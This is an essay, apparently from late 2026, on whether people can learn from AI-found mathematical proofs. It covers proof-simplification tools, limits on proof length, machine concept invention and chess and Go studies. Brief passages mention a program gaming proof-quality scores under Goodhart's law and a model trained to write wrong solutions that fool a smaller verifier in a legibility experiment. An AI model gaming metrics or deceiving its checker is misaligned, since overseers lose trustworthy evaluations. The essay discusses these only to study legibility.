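So y² − 10 must be 1, 3, 13, 39, 169 or 507, which makes y² equal to 11, 13, 23, 49, 179 or 517. The only square among these is 49. This version is a little longer than Macbeth's, but its trick of rearranging an equation into a product and then looking at the factors works on other problems. A program that only minimised length would choose Macbeth's version over this one.

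A proof can also be very short and give no hint of where it came from. Another of Macbeth's examples is a problem about a triangle with sides a, b and c, which asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative. Her solution writes down this expression:

```
  (a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)²
+ (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)²
+ (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²
```

No part of this expression can be negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. Multiplying it out and halving it gives the expression in the problem. A patient reader can check this, but few would know how to find it. Macbeth recommends proofs with a few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm, and says that people find them hard to write but easy to read. However, a proof that is easy to read may not help the reader solve the next problem.

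Programs can now do much of this cleaning up. ImProver, which Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite a Lean proof, then checks the new version in Lean and scores it on measures such as length and how explicitly it states its intermediate results. ProofOptimizer, from researchers at Meta, trains a model on its own successful simplifications, so it needs no human examples. Its developers reported that it shortened machine proofs by 87% on school competition problems and by 57% on harder university-level ones. Much larger reductions are possible, at least when the original is very wasteful, since the Riemann code was compressed by more than 99%.

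These scores only stand in for what a reader needs. Tao quotes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A program could raise ImProver's second score by stating intermediate results that nobody needs, or shorten a proof by packing five ideas into one line.

### Training a model to be clear

In 2024 researchers at OpenAI tried to reward clarity more directly, using school-level word problems. They trained a small model to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that the small one accepted. It also practised writing wrong solutions that fooled the small model, which was then trained to reject them. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions that were meant to be correct, even though the small model had been the only reader during training.

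The larger model, which was also trained to be clear, got fewer problems right than one trained only to reach correct answers. The researchers called this loss a "legibility tax". For certified proofs, mathematicians can avoid the loss during discovery by using one model to find a proof by any means that works and another to rewrite it for people, with Lean checking the new version. If the second model fails, the theorem is still proved.

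The OpenAI experiment tested whether people could spot mistakes, which matters less when a kernel has already checked the proof. A reader of the Riemann proof needs help understanding why the argument works. A model trained to make errors easy to see might also write better explanations, but that would need a separate test.

### Maps, translations and conversations

A proof with hundreds of thousands of lemmas is hard to start reading, even if it is clear. Teams that formalise mathematics often use a "blueprint", a prose outline with a map of which results depend on which. For the proof about primes above, the map would show C depending on B, and B on A. A program can draw the full map from the Lean code, but a map with 819,000 points is useless to a beginner, so someone has to choose which points to show.

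How often a proof uses a lemma is a poor guide to the lemma's importance. The most-used lemma may be trivial, such as x + 0 = x, while the central idea appears only once. The ground-up style of the machine proofs makes important lemmas harder to pick out because it adds citations. In the Euclid study, Heath's text has 1,889 citations, while the Opus proofs have about 3,575 per run and the Fable and Astra proofs more than 4,900 each. Many of the extra citations lead back to the same few basic assumptions, and removing those citations would be a sensible first step towards a readable map of the proof.

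Once readers have found the right part of the map, they need it in ordinary language. In 2023 Patrick Massot and Kyle Miller demonstrated a program that uses fixed rules to turn Lean proofs into prose. Readers can click on a step to see a more detailed argument for it, and continue down to the code itself. This is close to Leron's layout, with the advantage that the details stay hidden until someone asks for them. Prose produced by fixed rules is faithful to the code, but it makes routine steps look as important as the main idea. A language model can write a livelier account and leave out the routine parts, but it can also leave out something essential or describe an argument that the code doesn't contain.

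Readers can also question a model about a proof, somewhat as Tao questioned Buckmaster on the telephone. A model is available at any hour and can explain the same lemma differently to readers with different backgrounds. Its answers may be wrong, but a reader with some skill in Lean can ask it to state a doubtful claim formally and prove it, and Lean's kernel will check the proof.

Experience with e-Proofs suggests using explanations sparingly, since a reader who asks for every one may remember few of them. With the University of Warwick's *SE-Coach*, students instead answer questions about each statement in a proof and get feedback on their answers. The improvement of almost one standard deviation advertised on its project page comes from the Loughborough training, which did not involve the software. The psychologist Alexander Renkl suggests a compromise that seems sensible for either kind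 of tool, in which learners explain as much as they can themselves and ask for help when they get stuck.

### Digesting the unit-distance disproof

The best rewrites so far have come from mathematicians who studied a machine's argument in their own work, as Lei and Ren did with one about the Navier–Stokes equations. Another case began in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

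In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points on a flat surface. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. You can get more pairs by shrinking the grid until 1 is the length of a diagonal move that is possible in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a move of 8 squares one way and 1 the other is as long as a move of 7 and 4. There are 16 such moves, counting all directions. If you shrink the grid so that these moves have length 1, there are about 8n pairs.

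The two ways of writing 65, which is 5 × 13, come from the rule for multiplying sums of two squares. Multiplying more primes that are sums of two squares gives more moves, so the number of pairs per point can grow without limit, though extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In one common form of the conjecture, for any power above 1, even 1.01, the number of pairs is smaller than n to that power once n is large enough.

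Mathematicians checked and analysed the disproof, and Noga Alon and colleagues published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* later in 2026. In a commentary of this kind, unlike in a certificate, mathematicians can identify the older ideas in an argument, say which parts are new, look for a simpler version and suggest other problems to try. Readers also get the names of people who can answer questions.

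Such a commentary is an early step in what Tao calls proof digestion. By the time a result reaches the textbooks, people have usually found its natural level of generality, connected it to related results and replaced its first proof with a better one. He thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least. Experts have given some explanation of the unit-distance disproof, but they have had only months to digest it further.

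Few machine proofs get even that far. An online database of Erdős's problems contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, according to Tao. No expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so. The unit-distance problem was one of the most famous in its field, so its disproof is a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary result.

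### If a machine can prove it, can it explain it?

All this work may be temporary, because better models may write better explanations without much help. A system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have to draw on a huge amount of mathematics, and explaining a proof seems easier than finding one.

A test called First Proof gives this view some support. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online, and experts refereed four AI systems' answers for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. The models were publicly available in late May 2026, and each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. Tao, who reports these results, also reasons that if AI tools soon become capable of a good share of research mathematics, their exposition should improve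 considerably. But the referees were specialists judging short solutions, and newcomers may not be able to learn from a text that satisfies a specialist.

People who are good at finding proofs are often not good at explaining them. Thurston's early papers on foliations were correct but helped drive other mathematicians out of the field, and Bourgain's papers frustrated the young Tao. Explaining a proof requires knowing the listener as well as the subject, which is why Thurston needed two minutes with one audience and an hour with another. A model could have an advantage because it can write a separate version for every reader, which no human author has time to do.

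Training models to explain proofs is a bigger obstacle. Lean can check whether proofs are valid millions of times a day, but no tool can evaluate explanations as quickly and reliably. Reader ratings would be a weak training signal, because a reader may enjoy an explanation and remember little of it. A better signal would be whether the reader can later solve a new problem, but testing that takes time and costs money, and the results vary from person to person.

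*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model may rely on distinctions for which people have no concept. Researchers might find such a distinction inside the model and see what changes when they alter it, without being able to say what it means. If a model used distinctions like this to find a proof, it might be unable to generate an explanation of what made the proof seem promising.

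Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. There are more possible properties of a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. The same is true of the possible temperatures of a cup of tea, if temperature can take any value on a continuous scale, but that doesn't make tea incomprehensible. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to find out whether real models use indescribable properties.

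Even if models do find proofs by alien methods, every step of a finished proof follows by a rule that people already know. An explanation also doesn't have to describe how anyone found the proof. Students learn the factorisation of 507 without hearing about the failed attempts that came before it, and it still helps them with the next equation. So a model could be bad at describing how it found a proof and still be able to explain the mathematics.

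Experiments on readers could settle much of this argument. The Euclid study has already produced five machine proofs for each of 465 propositions, alongside Heath's translation. Researchers could give some students Euclid's proof, some a machine proof and some a rewritten machine proof, then test them all three weeks later on a proposition they had not seen. If students given the rewritten proofs did as well as those given Euclid's, researchers could repeat the test with doctoral students and a chapter of the Riemann proof.

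## Must some theorems have only proofs too long for people?

Rewriting a proof for people works only if the theorem has a proof that people could read. Some theorems with short statements have no such proof if you keep to a fixed set of axioms and rules. Logicians have known this since the 1930s, and the main argument is short.

### Why no formula can limit the length of proofs

Suppose a formula took the length of a provable statement and gave a limit on the length of its shortest proof. For example, the limit for statements of 100 symbols might be a trillion symbols. The limits could be as large as you like, provided a computer could work them out.

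You could then test mechanically whether any statement is provable. You would work out the limit, list every text up to that length, and run each one through a proof checker. If none of them proved the statement, it would be unprovable, because a provable statement's shortest proof would be on the list. The test would take absurdly long, but it would always finish.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such test exists. Turing's argument is about which programs eventually stop and which run forever. Suppose a program H could always predict this correctly. You could then write another program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts a stop and stopping if H predicts a loop. H would be wrong about that program, so H can't exist. Now, if a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does. So in a system that never proves a false statement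 of this kind, "program P stops" is provable exactly when P stops. A test for provability would therefore do H's job, which is impossible. (A longer argument covers every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic.)

So whatever formula you choose, some provable statement has only proofs longer than the formula allows. There are infinitely many of these statements, because if there were only finitely many, you could adjust the formula to cover them.

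This argument doesn't identify any of the theorems, but Pavel Pudlák gave explicit examples in the 1980s, which are described in *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026). For a large number k, one example is the statement that the system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. If the system is consistent, this statement is true, and the system can prove it by checking every text with fewer than k symbols. Pudlák showed that no proof can be much shorter than √k symbols. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the statement fits on a line or two, but its proofs need roughly 10⁵⁰ symbols, about one for every atom in the Earth.

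But anyone who assumes that the system is consistent can prove the same statement in one line, since a consistent system has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length.

### A stronger system can have much shorter proofs

In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that some theorems have far shorter proofs in stronger systems of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic deals with numbers, second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) explains the result, which logicians call speed-up. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof in one of these systems has some length L, but whose shortest proof in the system below is longer than g(L). If g(L) = 2ᴸ, for example, such a statement with a shortest proof of length 100 in the stronger system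 would need a proof longer than 2¹⁰⁰ in the weaker one. According to *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* (2008), Rohit Parikh proved in 1973 that second-order arithmetic has shorter proofs than first-order arithmetic.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a simple argument in 1971 that adding any axiom A that a system cannot already prove shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can limit. For any statement S, the new system can prove "A or S" in two lines, because A is an axiom. The old system can prove "A or S" exactly when S follows from the old axioms together with "not A". If a computable function limited how much longer the old system's proofs could be, you could find out whether S follows from those axioms by searching for an old-system proof of "A or S" up to that limit. That would be a test for provability, and no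 such test exists.

### Boolos's curious inference

Nobody would want to prove most statements of the form "A or S". In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published a much more vivid example, with five premises:

```
1.  f(n, 1) = 2
2.  f(1, x+1) = f(1, x) + 2
3.  f(n+1, x+1) = f(n, f(n+1, x))
4.  1 has property D.
5.  If x has property D, so does x+1.
```

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This looks obvious, since f(5, 5) is a whole number and you can reach every whole number from 1 by adding 1. But f grows very quickly.

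```
           x = 1    x = 2    x = 3      x = 4
f(1, x)      2        4        6          8
f(2, x)      2        4        8          16
f(3, x)      2        4        16         65,536
f(4, x)      2        4        65,536     a tower of 65,536 twos
```

A tower of four twos is 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2, which is 65,536. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The number f(5, 5) is far larger than anything in the table.

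In first-order logic, you can talk about individual objects but not about sets of them. The direct proof goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). Without lemmas, you can't leave out any of these steps. A proof that skipped the step from m to m + 1 would use only statements that are still true when D holds only up to m, and in that case the conclusion is false. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) therefore puts the number of steps at about f(5, 5).

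There is a short proof in second-order logic because its statements can be about sets. Call a set closed if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every closed set.

```
1.  N is closed.
2.  f(1, x) is in N for every x in N.
3.  If f(n, x) is in N for every x in N,
    then f(n+1, x) is in N for every x in N.
4.  So f(5, x) is in N for every x in N.       (use 3 four times)
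5.  5 is in N, so f(5, 5) is in N.
6.  The things with property D form a closed set,
    so everything in N has property D.
7.  So f(5, 5) has property D.
```

Lines 2 and 3 are the main steps. The argument for line 2 uses the set of all x for which f(1, x) is in N. This set contains 1, because f(1, 1) is 2. If it contains x, it also contains x + 1, because f(1, x+1) is f(1, x) + 2. It is therefore a closed set, so it must contain all of N. Line 3 works in the same way. If f(n+1, x) is in N, then applying f(n, …) to it gives another member of N, which is f(n+1, x+1) by the third premise.

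Ketland says the full second-order proof fills less than a page. *Boolos Curious Inference*, his version for the proof assistant Isabelle, divides it into 14 lemmas. The proof doesn't require anyone to work out f(5, 5).

Ketland also gives an everyday example. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. People see this immediately by comparing the two numbers, but a first-order proof that mentions only the people and houses, not numbers or sets, would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Boolos concluded from his own example that first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another.

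### How much a lemma can save

Simple lemmas can shorten a first-order proof a little. Premise 5 takes you from x to x + 1. Using it twice gives a lemma that takes you from x to x + 2, using that lemma twice gives one that takes you to x + 4, and the tenth lemma built this way takes you to x + 1,024.

More abstract lemmas can shorten the proof far more. Call a number a safe jump if adding it to any number with property D gives another number with property D. Then 1 is a safe jump, and doubling a safe jump gives another safe jump. Call a number b a booster if multiplying any safe jump by 2ᵇ gives a safe jump. Then 1 is a booster, because doubling works. If b is a booster, so is 2b, because you can multiply by 2ᵇ twice. Doubling 1 four times shows that 16 is a booster, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, is a safe jump.

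You can repeat the trick one level up. Call c a super-booster if multiplying any booster by 2ᶜ gives a booster. The same four doublings show that 16 is a super-booster, so 65,536 is a booster, and 2 to the power 65,536 is a safe jump. Each new level takes a few more lines and adds another 2 to the tower of exponents.

In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that you can always remove the lemmas from a first-order proof. In 1979 Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs grow at a modest rate with lemmas, but without them grow like an exponential tower of twos that gets taller with each theorem. In the example above, a page of reasoning about boosters replaces more than 2 to the power 65,536 single steps.

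Even this isn't enough for Boolos's inference. Each level of lemmas adds only one 2 to the tower, and f(5, 5) written as a tower of 2s has far more than f(4, 4) of them. According to Ketland, Boolos estimated that a proof in a standard first-order system would need at least f(4, 4) symbols. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) adds that the necessary lemma refers to all properties, so first-order logic can't express it.

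### Finding the right definition

Benzmüller and colleagues tested whether automated provers could find Boolos's short proof. The programs worked in higher-order logic, so they could express the proof, but none could find it without help. The researchers then gave them two definitions, one of a closed set and one of the condition that f(x, y) belongs to every closed set. With these, three programs succeeded. The fastest, E, took about 14 seconds, and Leo-III took nearly four minutes. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E took 0.3 seconds.

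The programs found the lemmas by themselves, including the equivalent of line 3 above, but couldn't produce the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to the programs' search methods, which are designed to avoid introducing new lemmas and concepts of this kind. These were specialised provers from 2022, and a current language model would probably do better, if only because Boolos's example is in its training data.

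A theorem may be teachable even if its known proof is very long. Here, one definition shortened a proof that nobody could ever write down to one that a student can learn in an afternoon.

But there is no practical method for finding such a definition, or for showing that none would help. If you already have a proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest one in the same system by trying every shorter text, but with 100 symbols and 3,000 characters to a page, there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. Special arguments such as Pudlák's show that some theorems have no short proof in a given system, though a stronger system may have one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) points out that two systems can prove the same statements of a certain kind even though no computable function limits how much longer the proofs are in one than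 in the other.

### What about theorems people care about?

Pudlák's statements are about proofs, and Boolos chose his function because it grows so fast. A more natural example is about trees, which are branching diagrams of points and lines. In 1960 Joseph Kruskal proved that in any endless list of finite trees, some tree fits inside a later one. Harvey Friedman later found a version about finite lists. For any number n, if the trees in a list have n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 points and so on, in that order, and the list is long enough, one of the trees must fit inside a later one.

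First-order arithmetic can prove this for each value of n, but not for all n at once. As n increases, the length of the shortest proof grows even faster than Boolos's function. Yet in 1963 Crispin Nash-Williams proved Kruskal's original theorem in a three-page paper by reasoning about infinite lists, and Friedman's version follows from it by a standard argument. Students can therefore learn a general theorem even though many of its cases have no readable proof in first-order arithmetic.

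All these examples have a short proof in some stronger system, which is how people know they are true. A theorem with no short proof in any system mathematicians accept would be much harder to recognise. It would most likely look like an ordinary unsolved problem. If a computer could prove it by brute force, it would look like the five-colour Schur number, for which nobody has found a short proof or shown that none exists.

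Many theorems that now have long machine proofs may also have proofs short enough for people. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, suggest that AI provers may be producing proofs that can hardly be compressed, and they cite speed-up results. But those results are about the shortest proof of a theorem, which may be very different from the proof a machine found. Yu and Jia didn't measure any AI proofs, and the code for the Riemann hypothesis later shrank by more than 99% in five days.

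### Is human mathematics the part that compresses?

People may rarely meet incompressible theorems because they avoid the parts of mathematics that contain them. Thurston called mathematics "amazingly compressible" in a 1990 passage that *The human brain and mathematics* (2021) reproduces. He wrote that you may struggle with an idea for a long time, but once you understand it, you can use it as a single step in other thinking. Aksenov and colleagues extend this idea, arguing that human mathematics is the tiny part of formal mathematics that compresses well through layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems.

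Aksenov and colleagues illustrate this with the way we write numbers. Counting to 999,999 with tally marks takes 999,999 marks. With additional symbols for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes only 54, nine of each of the six kinds. This works because only the number of marks matters, so you can group them in any order. But order matters in a sequence of letters, and they prove that even a fairly generous supply of abbreviations can't shorten every sequence by more than a constant factor.

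To find out which model fits real mathematics, they analysed about 464,000 items in Mathlib. For each item they counted the layers of references and recorded two lengths: the length as people had written it, and the length after replacing every reference with what it referred to, down to basic symbols. The typical written length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols however many layers there were, while the expanded length about doubled with each layer. One item in algebraic geometry would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The tally-mark model fits these results much better than the letter-sequence model does.

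The measurements show how much mathematicians save by building on earlier results. They are weaker evidence that human mathematics is special, because Mathlib contains only what people chose to put in it, and the measurements don't compare it with the rest of formal mathematics. You would also expect doubling at each layer in any library where a typical item uses two items from the layer below, and collections of computer programs may well show the same pattern. Mathlib's structure also partly reflects Lean. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* that the most central items in its network tend to be parts of Lean's machinery, and that an item's centrality is a poor guide to its mathematical importance.

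Aksenov and colleagues rely on a theoretical argument for their claim that most formal mathematics doesn't compress. If nothing satisfies every rule in a large random set of logical rules, like those in the puzzle about Pythagorean triples, that fact is a theorem. Experts believe that for a typical set, every proof of it has to work through an enormous number of cases. Aksenov and colleagues say that short proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But short proofs might exist and still be too hard to find, so the argument needs a stronger conjecture, NP ≠ coNP. Most experts believe that one too, so the conclusion is plausible. However, few people would probably want to learn a proof about a random set of rules.

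### Concepts or computation?

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, thinks that human mathematics contains so many concepts because people are bad at computing. One of his examples is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, but you could try arrangements for hours and learn almost nothing from each failure. The colours of the squares give a short proof. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A computer could prove the same result by trying every arrangement, without using the colours.

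Computer-assisted proofs give this view some support. Harald Helfgott proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes by combining a theoretical argument for large numbers with a computer check of the cases below about 10²⁷. Without computers, he would have needed a stronger theory that left fewer cases. The AI proofs of Euclid's propositions also give the view some support, since they return to definitions and basic assumptions much more often than Euclid's proofs do.

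A new concept can also make a proof harder to find. As Barkeshli and colleagues explain, naming more results makes proofs shorter but gives you more choices at each step. With 100 choices at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs. If extra concepts cut the proof to five steps but raise the choices to 1,000, there are only 10¹⁵. If they raise the choices to 100,000, there are 10²⁵ and the search is harder. A machine that can handle longer proofs might therefore do better with fewer concepts.

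But machines run out of computing power too, so for hard enough problems they need concepts as much as people do. On larger chessboards, simple proofs by splitting into cases grow exponentially with the width of the board, while the argument about colours stays the same length. No machine will ever carry out f(5, 5) steps.

Asvin G. imagined an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis with a 10,000-page Lean proof containing no reusable ideas. Claude's actual code was at first much longer than that, but it drew on ideas people had invented, such as theta functions and Stepanov's method. Most of the length turned out to be unnecessary, so it wasn't a sign that Claude had used computation in place of concepts.

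## Could people learn a branch of mathematics invented by a machine?

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis answers a question that a person asked in 1859, using objects that people had already defined. To invent a branch of mathematics, a machine would also have to come up with the questions and the objects.

Asvin G. describes how a person once did this. Seven bridges joined four pieces of land in the city of Königsberg, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. They learned very little by trying routes. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler noticed that whenever you enter a piece of land by one bridge, you have to leave by another, so each piece needs an even number of bridges, except where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg all four pieces had an odd number, with five bridges on one and three on each of the others, so no such walk exists.

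Euler's argument grew into graph theory, a branch with its own objects (networks of points and lines), definitions (a point's "degree" is the number of lines that meet there) and guiding questions, such as which networks let you walk along every line exactly once. It also includes judgments about which details matter. The answer to Euler's question depends on the number of bridges, not their length.

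A sense of what matters may be the hardest of these for a machine to supply. Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, points out that an automatic prover could list a million theorems, of which only a few would interest a mathematician. The axioms don't help in choosing those few. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Akshay Venkatesh quotes Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century and observed that axioms determine what an expression equals but don't lead anyone to ask the question.

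### Has a machine invented one yet?

In 1976 Douglas Lenat described a program, AM, that he said could judge which ideas were interesting. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, combined them into new ones and scored the results using rules of thumb. Lenat reported that it reached the whole numbers, then the primes, and then the numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat hadn't known of this last group, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915. Pantsar notes that critics attacked Lenat's claims heavily and that researchers have largely ignored his approach since.

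In the late 1990s Simon Colton's program HR produced the concept of a "refactorable" number, which is a number divisible by how many divisors it has. For example, 9 has three divisors, and 9 is divisible by 3. It later turned out that two mathematicians had already published the idea in 1990. Anyone can learn the concept in a minute because it is only a step or two from ideas they already know, but it did not lead to a new branch of mathematics.

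A stronger candidate is a pattern in elliptic curves. The earlier example, y² = x³ + 1 with remainders on division by 7, has four more solutions than expected. Number theorists record this as a₇ = −4, and a curve has a number like this for every prime. In 2022 researchers were using machine learning to guess from these numbers how plentiful a curve's solutions in fractions are. To see why the guesses were so good, they averaged the numbers for each prime over thousands of similar curves. The numbers for a single curve vary irregularly from prime to prime, but the averages rose and fell in a wave.

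The Institute for Advanced Study calls these patterns completely unexpected. The group named them murmurations, after the shifting shapes of flocks of starlings. *Murmurations* (2026) connects them with random matrix theory and with the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Number theorists learned about the patterns quickly and have written many papers on them. But the machine contributed only a clue that there was something to find. People drew the graphs, chose the name and asked the questions, all within an existing field.

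AI's best-known results of 2026 mostly settle questions that people had already asked. In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) similarly divided the advances into counterexamples and new uses of known methods. Both came out before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so they don't show whether this was still true in December. No machine is known to have produced a branch of mathematics with its own objects and questions, though one of the machine proofs that no expert has read could contain a new concept.

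### Gowers's test

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers proposed a way to recognise something close to this. He was writing soon after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, and he noticed that most of AI's famous successes had been examples or counterexamples. Experts were often amazed at first, then decided on a closer look that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable human with the right hint could have found it.

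He suggested that a better sign would be a proof whose method is new and surprising, seems beautiful and natural in hindsight, and is hard to stumble on by accident. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, another outlet had presented him as a sceptic, but he did not claim that AI would never produce such a proof, and he expected it to do so fairly soon.

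His standard is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which generalises a question about the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The deck has 81 cards, and the largest collection without a set has 20. The cap-set problem asks how large such a collection can be when the cards have more features. For 1,000 features, the earlier bounds allowed it to include very roughly one card in a thousand. The new bound allows fewer than one in 10³⁶.

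The proof was only a few pages long. Gowers says its method was utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and that a flurry of activity followed as people found out what it could do. Terence Tao restated the argument using a quantity now called slice rank, which mathematicians have since studied for its own sake. A surprising method can therefore start a small new subject.

Claude's chain of √X theta lifts is probably the closest a machine has come to passing Gowers's test. Levent Alpöge's reaction was that the chain was astonishing but could hardly have been anything else, which fits the test well. But he was steering the search, and few other people understand the argument well enough to say whether they agree. Follow-up work like that which came after the cap-set proof has barely begun. Gowers also raises the problem that an idea that looks original may have been in the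 model's training data.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a test that avoids the problem of training data. He would give a theorem prover "no access to any outside data or theory", state a deep conjecture, and ask whether it is true. Sarnak named the test after AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. He presented the test in a lecture in January 2025 and again in August 2026, and Gamburd quotes both versions.

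The conjecture he chose is Ramanujan's, from 1916. Multiply out this endless product:

```
q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴...  =  q − 24q² + 252q³ − 1,472q⁴ + 4,830q⁵ − ...
```

Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the number in front of qᵖ is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 5 the limit is about 13,975, and the actual number is 4,830. A teenager could understand the statement, but Pierre Deligne's proof, completed in 1974, relied on a huge theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built over the previous two decades. A prover that started from nothing would have to find a proof that doesn't need this theory or invent a replacement for it.

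Sarnak expects provers to fail, because mathematicians need theories to understand and communicate ideas. He thinks AI will produce derivatives of human theories, much as the chess program Stockfish extends what people know about chess. Gamburd considers OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof derivative in the same way, because the agents started from published human work. The same goes for the Riemann proof. Any language model trained on mathematical papers is ineligible for the test, however good its results.

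The tests are useful together because they measure different things. A method can seem natural only after people have understood it, so any method that passes Gowers's test must be learnable. Sarnak's test is about where a proof came from, and a prover could pass it with an argument that nobody can follow. Sarnak says that if his prediction is wrong, we would know that statements of great interest are true without understanding why, and would have to rethink what mathematics is.

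### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess without using human games, so researchers could test whether people can learn what it discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers found cases where the program rated one line of play above another, and looked for a pattern in the numbers that was stronger along the higher-rated line. Suppose, for simplicity, that each list had only three numbers. If positions on the higher-rated line gave (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 0), and positions on the lower-rated line gave (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 3), the second number would distinguish the two lines. A high second number would be a candidate for a concept,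 even if nobody could say what it meant.

Many patterns found this way are useless to a player, so the researchers tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the wrong moves in positions where the concept was strong. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept if the weaker version improved. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human play.

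The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions. All four improved. Nobody gave them a definition in words, so they had to work out the ideas from examples.

This is encouraging, but four people are a very small sample, and each of them saw only a few dozen positions. In a round of 12 positions, one lucky guess raises a player's score by 8 percentage points. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from warming up. A more serious limitation is that Schut and colleagues had already thrown out the concepts that a weaker program couldn't learn before they concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp. The study shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero knows,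 but it doesn't measure how much they can't learn.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide evidence on a much larger scale. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero that, unlike AlphaZero, learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the move a superhuman program would have chosen.

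The quality of human play in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation, and these new moves were better than earlier novelties. One famous change was invading a corner at its "3-3 point" very early in the game. Teachers used to discourage this, but AI programs did it often, and professionals now do it too.

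Given the timing, AI very probably contributed to the improvement. But a player can get a better score by memorising good openings without knowing why they are good, and a program that judges moves will give higher scores to anyone who copies programs. So the study is strong evidence that people can use what a machine has found, but weaker evidence that they understand it.

### How mathematics differs from games

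According to Boston Review, an argument about AI circulating among mathematicians starts with the earlier claim that a machine could never solve Go. The comparison is natural but leaves out some of what makes a branch of mathematics hard to learn.

The pieces and legal moves in chess are fixed, so a concept such as a "bad bishop" only helps a player choose among moves that were already available. Asvin G. calls such a concept implicit. Euler's "degree", the number of bridges at a place, is an explicit concept because it made a new move possible. You can now count the places with an odd number of bridges instead of trying routes. A machine's new branch might contain hundreds of explicit concepts, each defined in terms of the others, and a learner would need many of them before reaching a familiar question.

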